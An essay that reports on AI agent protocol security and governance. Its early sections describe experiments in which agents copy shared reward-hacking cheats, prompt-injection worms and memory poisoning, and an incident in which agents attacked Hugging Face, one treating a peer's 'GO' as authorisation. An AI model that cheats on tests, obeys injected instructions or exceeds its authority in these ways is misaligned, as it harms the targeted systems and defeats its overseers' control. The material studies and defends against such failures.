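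### Cheating that spread with no attacker

Behaviour can also spread when nobody has planted anything. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Cheating meant writing code to produce the wrong answer the test required, which the instructions forbade. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

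Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

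Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. Part of this gap probably arose because teams with no cheats in their records were more likely to have problems on which cheating was difficult. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained. With no cheats in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and with one accepted cheat, 96% did. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. The effect is therefore large, though for the main model it is smaller than the best-known figures suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

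A rejected cheat can still do harm because it shows other agents how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Apart from the planted cheater, Vaid did not control which neighbours cheated, so differences between networks may explain some of this gap. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On the other problem, which a third of the agents worked on, none copied the cheat.

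The cheat spread as an example rather than an instruction, so even a protocol that perfectly separated instructions from data would have let it through. The experiments do not show that agent standards make such spread more likely, because the agents shared an ordinary file and Vaid did not compare protocols. Standards could still affect how far examples spread and which labels accompany them. A2A, for instance, has a status for completed tasks, which an agent might mistake for approval of how another agent did the work. Nobody has yet tested whether agents make that mistake.

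Google DeepMind saw something similar in a group of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a way to fool the proof checker. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

### What A2A checks about a sender

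A2A treats another company's agent much like any other web application, according to A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that a server must authenticate incoming requests, but the sender's identity is sent with the web connection, for example in an OAuth token, not in the message. Each developer decides what an authenticated sender may do. The receiving software can therefore identify the sender, but the model may receive only the text unless the software adds the sender's name.

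Agent Cards can carry a digital signature, which lets a client detect whether anyone has altered the card, for instance by replacing the address the client should send work to. Ghumare points out that a valid signature doesn't settle whether the organisation behind it deserves trust. Many clients may not check signatures at all. In the agent framework AG2, signing and verifying cards are separate options that developers have to switch on, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

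The hotel agent in the example would pass these checks, because its identity is genuine, its login is valid and nobody has altered its card. Authentication shows who sent the latest message, but not where each sentence in it came from. The hotel agent is a confused deputy, because it passes on an anonymous reviewer's instructions under its own trusted identity. A2A also keeps agents "opaque", which means they do not share their memory or tools. This protects each company's data, but it prevents the travel assistant from seeing what the hotel agent had read.

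A2A's one feature aimed at risky requests lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorization. If the agent that assigned the task cannot decide, it can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. The pause itself grants no permission. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) observes that the specification deliberately leaves open what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. Two companies could therefore both follow A2A and disagree about whether an earlier approval still applies.

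### Sustained spread in deployed systems

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a self-replicating instruction sustaining itself among deployed agents with different owners. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for one on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with tens of thousands of members at its peak. They found several attempts but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. On their own version of the site, their messages also failed to spread until they added a conventional computer virus that overwrote the agent's start-up file, and even then the spread was only moderate. *AgentWorm* reports a complete cycle of infection in a production-scale ecosystem, but the researchers launched that attack themselves.

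Agents from different companies may have had too little contact so far to test how instructions spread between them. Lumar's *A2A agent card* reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built A2A into their agent platforms, but that Lumar could not verify any publisher of a card on the open web. If most A2A agents talk only to agents that their own company has chosen, their good record is weak evidence of what would happen with unfamiliar agents. *A2A Protocol* found no A2A entries in the US vulnerability database as of May 2026, but an instruction can spread through valid messages without a flaw that the database would list.

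The closest case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) helps to explain how the agents came together. The agent that started the main message board did not know that others had already set up a different one, so at least these two boards arose independently.

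The investigators' figures strengthen the case that agents joined the attack through contagion. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose to more than 90% of the 533 agents active during that period. Nine of the 30 agents the investigators sampled had received work that traced back to a single coordinator.

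OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because the attack seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part. After problems with impersonation, some agents devised a way to sign their messages. A signature could have confirmed which agent posted "GO", but not whether that agent had the right to authorise an attack.

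Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cautions that it is unclear how strongly the goals spread. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion. OpenAI also found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in this evaluation. The incident is strong evidence that goals can pass between agents on real systems, but it provides little evidence about how readily this would happen between ordinary products.

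### Which condition each remedy breaks

The easiest remedy with good evidence is a warning, which makes the receiving agent less likely to act on instructions passed to it. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions, the agent became immune to their messages, including ones written to overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Agent frameworks could include such a paragraph by default.

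Warnings were less effective at stopping agents from copying a cheat they saw in the record. In Vaid's teams, after an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a label, and 82% did when it showed the cheat as accepted. It therefore matters that warnings arrive before an automatic check approves bad work.

Origin labels, which tell the model where a piece of text came from, are also meant to stop the receiver from acting on it. The *Mind Viruses* experiments offer some support for them, since agents were harder to infect when they believed they were on a social network. But when Vaid told GPT-4.1 agents that the record merely described what teammates had done, cheating fell only from 86% to 80%. A label also has to stay with the text each time it passes between agents. If the hotel agent rewrites the review in its own words, the travel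 assistant may see only the hotel agent's name as the source.

Limits on re-delegation restrict what one agent can pass to another. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft, defines attenuation as narrowing authority at each step, so that no agent can give another more authority than it has itself. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), also a draft, would tie each access token to a particular agent and task. Limiting the number of hand-offs would also cap the size of an outbreak. If each infected agent infects two others and a task can change hands at most three times, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 infected agents, including the first.

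These limits apply to requests, which travel away from the user, but the hotel agent's planted instruction arrived in an answer. Answers travel back towards the user, and under attenuation each agent that receives one has at least as much authority as the agent it asked. Systems therefore need checks on answers as well as limits on re-delegation.

Human checkpoints can stop an agent from acting, but an instruction may pass through many agents before one of them attempts anything that needs approval. The person would then see a request to pay for a hotel room, but not the review that influenced it. Checkpoints might do more good when an agent saves something for later. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that separating data from instructions does not deal with text that an agent stores in a file and automatically reloads. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways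 in ten days* (2026) describes a test in which, more than half the time, a single email led an agent to save an attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without telling the user.

People would soon tire of approving every update an agent makes to its notes. Asking them only when the agent changes a file that loads at start-up would be more practical. The chain experiment suggests this could work well, since messages stored elsewhere infected the next agent 17% of the time, compared with 55% for messages in start-up files. A2A does not govern what an agent saves, so the software that runs the agent would have to ask for approval.

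## How a correction reaches software already in use

Most of the remedies for agents, such as asking for approval before an agent edits its start-up file, require changes to software that people already use. Distributing a change often takes longer than writing it. For example, the restriction on AutoRun was available for 15 months before most Windows users received it.

### Publishing, shipping, deploying and refusing

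A correction to an agent standard can go through four stages. The maintainers publish it in the specification. SDK developers then include it in a new release of their library. The people who run hosts and servers deploy it by updating their products. Finally, other systems can refuse connections from those that lack it.

The first three stages can happen at different times even in a well-organised release. MCP's July 2026 specification and four official SDKs that supported it came out on the same day, but Anthropic was still rolling out support across its Claude products. A weather server whose developer has lost interest may never reach the third stage.

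Refusal is the only stage that affects software nobody maintains. When a host refuses to connect to the old weather server, the host's users stop relying on it and the server's owner has a reason to update it, but the server keeps its flaw. Refusal does not protect against attackers who connect to the server directly. In DNS rebinding, a malicious web page sends the commands, so a vulnerable server stays vulnerable no matter how many hosts have stopped using it.

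Some corrections work when only one side of a connection adopts them. A host that ties approval to exact tool descriptions protects its users with every server, old or new. The issuer check against mix-up attacks is harder to spread because both sides must adopt it.

### A model of the uncorrected share

Suppose a share b of installations is abandoned and never updates, while each of the others updates with probability u in any given month. After t months, the uncorrected share is

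b + (1−b)(1−u)^t

If half of all installations are abandoned and never update, and 20% of the remaining uncorrected installations update each month, about 53% of all installations are still uncorrected after a year. These rates are illustrative, not measured. The 53% consists of all the abandoned installations and about 7% of the maintained ones (0.8^12). Raising the monthly update rate to 50% only reduces the uncorrected share to about 50%, whereas halving the abandoned share and leaving the update rate at 20% reduces it to about 30%.

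The same formula gives the cost of refusing uncorrected systems, since it shows how many would lose their connections.

| When everyone starts refusing | Installations cut off |
|---|---|
| After 3 months | 76% |
| After 6 months | 63% |
| After 12 months | 53% |
| After 24 months | 50% |

Waiting until the twelfth month instead of the third spares 22% of installations. Waiting another year spares only another 3%, because almost all the remaining installations are abandoned and their owners will not respond to more notice.

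The model counts every installation equally. If the abandoned half handled only 5% of tool calls, about 12% of calls would go through uncorrected software after a year. Real update rates also vary, because a well-publicised attack can prompt many people to update at once.

### The 2025 study of 8,401 projects

Estimating b requires knowing how many MCP projects are abandoned. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected listings from six marketplaces in the summer of 2025. After merging duplicates, they had 16,950 servers and 363 clients. Removing placeholders, unmodified copies and projects without working code left 8,060 servers and 341 clients. In a manual check of 500 entries, their filter identified invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy.

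Of the remaining servers, 40.9% had changed within the previous 90 days and 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year. The second figure can't reliably measure abandoned MCP servers. Data collection ended in September 2025, less than ten months after MCP's release, so a project untouched for a year would be older than MCP. The filter was also supposed to exclude projects with no changes in 12 months. Some entries may not have been MCP servers, or the dates may be wrong.

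In Kraishan's census of the official registry, 2,548 (15%) of the 17,190 entries with a usable GitHub address pointed to code that was no longer there. Some of those projects may have moved or become private, and some projects whose code is still online may be abandoned. Both studies therefore give only a rough indication of b.

Guo and colleagues also found heavy reliance on shared code. JavaScript accounted for 55.0% of the servers and Python for 38.3%, so a flaw in a popular library for either language could affect thousands of servers. The reliance was most striking among Java servers, which overwhelmingly use the Spring framework, but only 126 of the servers were written in Java. The data-checking libraries zod and pydantic, common among TypeScript and Python servers, are probably more important. A fix to one of these libraries takes an extra step to reach users compared with a fix to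 a server's own code, because each server must first adopt the new version of the library.

The study also measured the move to a new transport. MCP's original method for reaching remote servers, HTTP+SSE, relied on long-lived connections. The March 2025 version deprecated it and introduced Streamable HTTP. By August 2025, 95 of the 341 clients (28%) supported the replacement. If every client started without it, about 6% of the clients still lacking it added it each month. The true rate was probably lower, since some clients will have been new and supported it from the start, but clients that only launch local servers did not need it.

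The figures for the other transports are less clear. In their introduction, Guo and colleagues put stdio at 38.1% of clients, but they later report that 339 of the 341 clients support it. They do not explain the difference, though the first figure may refer to each client's main transport.

### Which versions servers ran in late 2026

*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better data on updating. The study drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the official registry and tested them on 24 October and again on 24 November 2026. Each server received one request in the style of the July 2026 version and one in the older style, both without a login.

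| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both protocols | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Among servers whose protocol could be identified, the share using only the old one fell from 80% to 73%. Most of this fall came from servers that began to answer in the new protocol as well, since the share fell from 78% to 73% among the 540 servers identifiable in both months. The rest came from servers whose protocol could no longer be identified, including 62 old-only servers that became unreachable, 46 of them at a single host.

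Of the 422 servers that appeared to support only the old protocol in October and that the researchers could read both times, 27 (6.4%) supported the new one by November. Sixteen of the 27 were under one domain and had responded to October's new-style request by requiring a login, so they may already have supported the new protocol. Excluding every server with that ambiguity leaves 10 upgrades among 386 servers, or 2.6%.

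Even if no server were abandoned, 45% of old-only servers would remain unchanged after a year at a monthly rate of 6.4%, and 73% would at a rate of 2.6%. One month of data is too little to predict a year, but both rates are far below the 20% in the illustration.

New servers probably explain much of the growth in support for the July version. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found that only 3 of 188 servers supported it four weeks after release. Of the 991 servers in their sample with a known history, 581 first appeared in the registry after that count.

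Many servers were more than one version behind. When the researchers requested the November 2025 version in the old style, 185 (35%) of the 523 servers that accepted the request replied with an earlier version. Seventeen replied with the original November 2024 version, which had no authorization rules.

An old protocol version does not prove that a server is insecure, because the developer can fix a flaw without changing versions. Owners also have little reason to upgrade quickly while clients still accept the old protocol. The sample gives an obscure server the same weight as a popular one, and the version figures leave out most servers that require a login. The study is therefore better evidence about the many small public servers than about the few that handle most tool calls.

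### MCP's deprecation policy

Before July 2026, MCP had no fixed rule for retiring features. In March 2025, its maintainers added a way to send several messages in one batch, then removed it three months later. They deprecated HTTP+SSE without setting a removal date.

The policy adopted for the July version of Model Context Protocol classes each feature as Active, Deprecated or Removed. A feature must normally stay Deprecated for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it so. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules releases for March and September, so features deprecated in July 2026 will remain until at least 28 September 2027, fourteen months later.

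One of those features is sampling, which malicious servers used to send prompts to the model in Maloyan and Namiot's tests. The July version stopped servers from sending unsolicited prompts this way, but according to Model Context Protocol, a server can still make requests while it is handling a call from the client.

The maintainers can shorten the wait to 90 days for an active security risk if there is a published security advisory or documented attacks, and no way to reduce the risk while keeping the feature. Even then, they have to deprecate the feature in one release and remove it in a later one. With releases six months apart, the wait would be six months unless they published an extra version.

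Removing a feature also changes only the specification, and SDKs may keep the feature for products that use an older version. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the Python SDK still implements everything that the July version deprecated but now issues warnings. The TypeScript SDK handles both the old and new protocols, as Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* explains. Developers who wrote their own implementation receive no warning, because MCP's messages have no field for one. The policy doesn't specify how long SDKs must support old versions.

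Official sources give different dates for when HTTP+SSE may be removed. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows its removal three months after the policy became final, so the March 2027 version could drop it. In its release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) promises a "year-long offramp", which implies July 2027. The Agentic AI Foundation's migration guide, *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), also gives July 2027, but it was published a week before the final specification. A developer who plans for July 2027 could still be using HTTP+SSE when it is removed.

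### Stability and exposure

A long transition makes a standard more attractive, because companies can build on it without fearing that their products will stop working in a few months. It can also help security, because when updates often break things, people learn to postpone them, including the ones that fix vulnerabilities.

Supporting older protocol versions keeps unsafe behaviour in use for longer. A server that accepts both the old and new versions also lets an attacker choose the older one. Large companies that implement MCP benefit from stability, but they told its maintainers that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

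Long notice alone may not achieve much. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found 49 of 51 Python applications still worked with Python 2 about eight years after the release of Python 3. In research they cite on applications that depended on a retired language model, most observed switches to another model came after the retirement date, when requests to the old one had begun to fail. Many developers evidently wait until something breaks, so a firm date probably matters more than an extra year of warning.

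The conflict is less severe when maintainers can separate a security fix from a new interface. For example, a client can check issuers and still connect to servers that use the old protocol. SDK maintainers could therefore also add such fixes to older releases, so that cautious companies are protected without migrating.

### Who could force a correction

The precedents differ in how many parties had to agree before a correction took effect.

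| Precedent | Who could force a correction | What was beyond their reach |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRun | Microsoft, through Windows Update | Computers that did not receive updates |
| Browser plugins | A few browser makers, by removing support | People who kept an old browser |
| OAuth | No single party, since each provider controlled only its own logins | Other providers and their clients |
| Package registries | The registry's operator, by removing packages and revoking tokens | Copies that users had already installed |

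MCP has no equivalent of Windows Update, and power over its corrections is divided among several groups.

SDK maintainers can change a default for everyone who installs the next release, but they cannot update copies already in use. A developer who pins an old release will not receive the change.

Registries can remove a listing, which protects people who have not yet installed the server, but a client that has saved the address will keep connecting. The thousands of dead links in Kraishan's census suggest that the official registry does not remove entries just because their source code is no longer available.

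**Cloud gateways** pass messages between a company's agents and remote servers, so they can block an outdated version or a dangerous tool for the whole company. The July version makes this easier by requiring each web request to include its method and tool name in a header. Servers must reject a request if the header and message body don't match, so a client can't get a forbidden tool past the gateway by putting a harmless name in the header. But gateways can check only the traffic that companies send through them, which excludes local servers that use stdio.

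Companies that host servers for others may have a gentler option, which is to update the software themselves. Wang and colleagues give the example of QUIC, a protocol for faster web connections. Large operators changed their QUIC settings across all their systems almost at once, while people who ran their own servers took years. The 16 MCP servers that changed together under one domain fit this pattern, although the researchers could not determine what caused the change.

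Hosts have the most power because they decide which servers an agent can use, including local ones. A few companies could have a large effect. PostHog reports that Claude Code, OpenAI and Cursor together account for about 60% of the use of its own server, though the mix may differ on other servers.

Microsoft has already used this power in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Soankamble Rakesh Kumar (2025) complained on Atlassian's user forum that Copilot Studio had stopped supporting HTTP+SSE that August and so could not connect to Atlassian's server. Server operators have also set dates for ending old connections. Keboola's *SSE Transport Deprecation* gives a cutoff of 1 April 2026, and Atlassian announced that its old endpoint would close on 30 June 2026, ten months after Copilot Studio's change.

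A single host's refusal has less effect when its competitors keep accepting the old behaviour. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude still supports the HTTP+SSE transport and three earlier versions of MCP's authorization rules. A host that refuses first may lose customers who need an old server, so each host has a reason to wait for the others. Browser makers faced the same problem with plugins, but they could point users to web pages that no longer needed plugins, whereas someone who depends on an abandoned server may have no replacement.

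Hosts also can't refuse a flawed server if they can't detect the flaw. A server declares its protocol version, but that doesn't show whether the server checks tokens properly. A calendar server could declare the July 2026 version and still accept a token issued for the weather server.

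## Who governs agent standards

A host can only enforce rules that somebody has written. Whoever controls a standard's text decides what it requires, and whoever controls the reference SDKs decides what most developers get by default. The owner of the name decides which products may use it, and funders decide whose work to pay for. Microsoft had all four kinds of control over Windows, so it could restrict AutoRun once it decided to. For MCP, control has been split among different parties since December 2025.

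### Four kinds of control over MCP

MCP began as an internal project at Anthropic, which at first had full control of it. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The other founding contributions were AGENTS.md from OpenAI and goose, an agent framework, from the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

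| What is at stake | Who controls it | Limit on that control |
|---|---|---|
| The specification's text | MCP's lead maintainers and core maintainers | Anyone can copy the text and publish a rival version under another name |
| The official SDKs | The maintainers of each library, including staff of Microsoft (C#) and Google (Go) | Developers can keep an old release or write their own library |
| The name | The Linux Foundation, which normally takes over a donated project's trademarks | Software can use the protocol without using the name |
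| The money | The foundation's governing board, and the companies that employ the maintainers | The board does not decide technical changes |

The foundation started with 49 member companies in three tiers: eight Platinum, 18 Gold and 23 Silver. The Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members of Linux Foundation funds pay more for a higher tier, and top-tier members usually get a board seat each while the others share a few. The founding announcement doesn't include the fees or the board's voting rules, so it doesn't show how much influence a Platinum membership buys.

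The Agentic AI Foundation's *News* page reports that another 97 members joined in February 2026, which would bring the total to 146 if no members had left. It also names David Nalley of Amazon Web Services as the new chair of the governing board, which handles budgets, membership and the admission of new projects. The MCP project kept control of its technical decisions when it joined the foundation.

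### How a proposal becomes part of MCP

MCP's maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. A small group of core maintainers decides on changes to the specification. The lead maintainers choose the core maintainers and can veto their decisions. One of the two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, co-created MCP at Anthropic.

Lauber's proposal for the issuer check, the defence against mix-up attacks, is a good example of a change that went through. Under the rules in force when MCP joined the foundation, a proposal goes through these steps:

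1. The author publishes a document that sets out the problem, the new wording, the effect on existing software and the security implications.
2. A maintainer agrees to sponsor it. If nobody does so within six months, the core maintainers can close the proposal without ruling on its merits.
3. The sponsor works on the text with the author, then takes it to the core maintainers. They accept it, reject it or send it back for changes.
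4. Somebody builds a working implementation, after which the proposal becomes final.
5. The maintainers include the change in the next version of the specification.

Lauber's proposal took 125 days to go from submission to the new version of the specification, which is fast for a security rule that many companies have to implement. Its progress also depended on a few people. A proposal that no maintainer finds interesting can fail at the second step without anyone having to explain why.

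Working groups prepare many of the larger changes. The charter of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) Agents working group limits it to behaviour where MCP systems connect and excludes how hosts and servers work internally. This limit is sensible for an interoperability standard, but many defences against prompt injection belong inside the host. For example, a host can block tools that send data out after the agent has read untrusted text.

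### The IETF's open process

The IETF, which standardises OAuth, has no members and charges nothing to join its mailing lists. People take part as individuals, though employers usually pay for their time. Working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than majority vote. The chairs judge whether the group has dealt with the objections, even if some people still disagree. Before a group exists, its supporters usually hold a Birds of a Feather (BoF) session to find out whether others want the work done. The IETF's leadership then has to approve a charter that sets the group's scope.

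Attendance is broad for a technical committee. The July 2026 meeting in Vienna had 1,902 registrations, 35% of them remote, and 22% of participants were attending for the first time, according to figures presented there (IETF, 2026).

The IETF's work on agents started slowly. A side meeting in Montreal in November 2025 drew 125 people in person and about as many online. One of its organisers later argued in the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) that standards from an open body usually reach further than a single vendor's. The Internet Society describes a second meeting, in March 2026, as an effort to coordinate the various initiatives. That meeting was not meant to form a group. The first formal attempt to form one came in Vienna on 23 July, under the name agentproto.

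### What agentproto proposed

The charter in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) had three deliverables. The first was a session protocol, which would keep a long interaction between agents and tools coherent across voice, text and large files. For example, if several agents are arranging a user's business trip and the user says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", the cancellation has to reach the right agents, including those at other companies, without disturbing the rest. The second was a framework describing how this protocol would fit with others for identity, login and transport. The third was a set of documents on use cases and gaps in existing protocols.

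The charter excluded agent discovery, how agents make decisions, and "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating. It did cover asking the user to confirm an action. Any new work on agent identity would go to the IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) group, and any on authorization to its OAuth group.

The chairs of the IETF's agentproto session asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The results come from the draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), which one of the chairs compiled with Anthropic's Claude from human notes, chat messages and slides.

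| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
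| Would you help write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Attendees rejected the scope by more than three to one but still wanted a working group by three to one. If the same roughly 210 people answered both questions, at least 68 of them held both views. The two views were compatible because the question on the slide was about a charter "based on" the draft, which left room to change it. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, also warned that people might have understood "is it correct" to mean "is it complete". None of the counts is binding, since the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists.

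Much of the criticism was that the group wanted to do too much. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest set of features that agents need and existing protocols lack. Stephen Farrell worried that passing authorization information between agents was very complicated and that nobody had shown how to do it safely. He suggested waiting for someone else to build a proof of concept. Ted Hardie wanted to rewrite the charter around passing context from one party to the next.

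Others doubted that anyone would use the result. Santosh Pallagatti pointed out that MCP and A2A already manage context at scale, and asked why their developers would rebuild on a new layer. Maxwell Gerber noted that MCP was about to remove sessions, which it did five days later. The last row of the table gives some support to these doubts. Only 110 people answered the question about implementation, which the chairs had added during the meeting, and 42 of them said yes.

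It is unclear whether agentproto has received a charter since then. The agenda of another IETF session in November 2026 lists it as related work alongside four established working groups, but does not give its status.

### Agent identity, discovery and audit

Other IETF groups are working on narrower problems. WIMSE has adopted a draft on agent identity. When a group adopts a draft, it takes over the text from the original authors but doesn't necessarily approve its contents. An adopted draft can still change greatly or lapse, as the first draft with OAuth's issuer field did.

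One hard question is what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups in November 2026 on the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If a travel assistant creates a second agent to compare hotels, a hotel's website may need to know which program is calling, which copy of it, or only that somebody has authorised the booking. Flanagan observes that knowing which software made a request is very little help in deciding whether to allow it.

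The draft charter of DAWN, a proposed IETF group on agent discovery, excludes methods for evaluating trust, apart from securing the messages that the parties exchange. So DAWN would help an agent find another agent, WIMSE would help it check who the other agent is, and OAuth would limit what it can do. Prompt injection, which plays a part in most agent failures, doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Each exclusion is reasonable by itself, since groups that take on too much tend not to finish their work, but together the exclusions leave no group clearly responsible for prompt injection.

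*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication between standards bodies than one might expect. Duplication is more common among companies. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists three protocols abbreviated ACP and quotes an analyst who calls the situation "a land grab". A newer protocol, Agentic Resource Discovery, has authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which services they find.

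### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST is a government agency, but it isn't writing a rival to MCP. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three "pillars":

- Industry-led standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and publishes voluntary guidelines. It also works to keep the US in a leading position at international standards bodies.
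- Community-led protocols. NIST tries to remove barriers to interoperability, while the National Science Foundation pays for work on the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.
- Research. NIST studies how to authenticate agents and develops security tests that could inform both protocol designers and buyers.

The initiative started with requests for advice. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on agent security by 9 March, and another part of NIST asked for them on a concept paper about agent identity and authorization by 2 April. Listening sessions were planned from April. These steps contribute to a standard but don't change what MCP or A2A requires.

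The second pillar may matter more than it first appears, because it could pay for security work that no vendor wants to fund. It is less clear that NIST is neutral. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists wide adoption of agents and "cementing U.S. dominance" as aims alongside security. The listening sessions were about barriers to adoption, and companies that want to use agents have more to say about those than people harmed by agents do.

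### Does a neutral foundation remove vendor control?

The Linux Foundation describes itself as a "neutral home" for MCP. The argument that this frees the standard from any one company goes roughly as follows:

1. The company that created the standard can no longer withdraw it or close it to competitors.
2. No single company controls the foundation.
3. Whoever controls the foundation controls the standard.
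4. Therefore no single company controls the standard.

The first premise is true, and it is the main benefit of the donation. MCP's text and code were already open, so competitors could have kept developing a copy if Anthropic had lost interest or changed its terms. But they would have needed a new name, and users would have had to work out which version to follow. A company such as OpenAI can now build on MCP with less fear that a rival will take it away.

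The second is probably true, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are competitors, and each has reason to stop the others from taking over the board.

The board can't approve or reject changes to MCP, so its balance of members does not ensure that the specification is balanced. This separation prevents a company from buying a rule with a larger membership fee, but it also allowed the people who wrote MCP's rules before the donation to keep writing them afterwards, with the same veto.

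How much this matters depends on whether maintainers follow their employers' interests. They serve as individuals, and a maintainer who openly put an employer first would lose the others' trust. But companies pay them to work on MCP, and they may sincerely share their employer's view of what is practical. In the dispute over how MCP launches local servers, OX Security complained to Anthropic, and the reply that OX published came from Anthropic, not the foundation. Some of that exchange may have predated the donation, so it is only weak evidence of who was in charge.

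The proposals are public and could provide better evidence. Researchers could record the employer of each author, sponsor and opponent, then check how often proposals succeeded when Anthropic's staff objected to them. If none did, the donation would have changed little about who controls the text. A high success rate for Anthropic's own proposals would be weaker evidence of control, because its staff know MCP well and may write better proposals.

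Even if no single company controls MCP, companies as a group may. All 49 founding members of the foundation were companies, and most of them sell software or cloud services. They compete with each other but may agree that a costly safeguard should stay optional, and having many members would not correct a bias they all share. The matching replies that OX received from competing organisations may be an example of such agreement.

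The IETF has this problem too. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) lists nine people who proposed the agentproto meeting. Three worked for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Alibaba, Nokia and China Mobile, while the ninth gave a personal address. None came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. Cisco also hosted that week's IETF meeting. Most of these companies build or run networks, and a protocol for live voice and video between agents suits their business. Of the five companies, only Cisco was a founding member of the Agentic AI Foundation.

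At the IETF, outsiders objected before the work began, and the network companies couldn't get their proposed scope approved even though they had set the meeting's agenda. Anyone may also comment on an MCP proposal, but people chosen by the lead maintainers make the decision.

### Are slower standards safer?

MCP's maintainers published two versions of their specification between the Montreal side meeting and the end of July 2026. The IETF held several meetings in that time but did not agree on a scope. Defenders of the slower process say it produces safer standards because more review helps authors find and fix security flaws before anyone depends on the result.

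The vote on agentproto's scope supports the claim about review. A group of about 200 people, many of whom had worked on earlier internet protocols, found serious problems with the plan while it was still easy to change. Cullen Jennings, one of the proponents, cited the IETF's rigour on privacy and security as a reason to do the work there, and added that some uses of agents may not be possible with reasonable security today. A company with a product to ship has less reason to conclude this.

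Review may not find a standard's flaws. The IETF's process missed the mix-up attack in OAuth 2.0, which academics found only when they tried to prove OAuth secure. More ordinary discussion among people who shared OAuth's assumptions might not have revealed the attack, so the kind of review seems to have mattered more than the amount.

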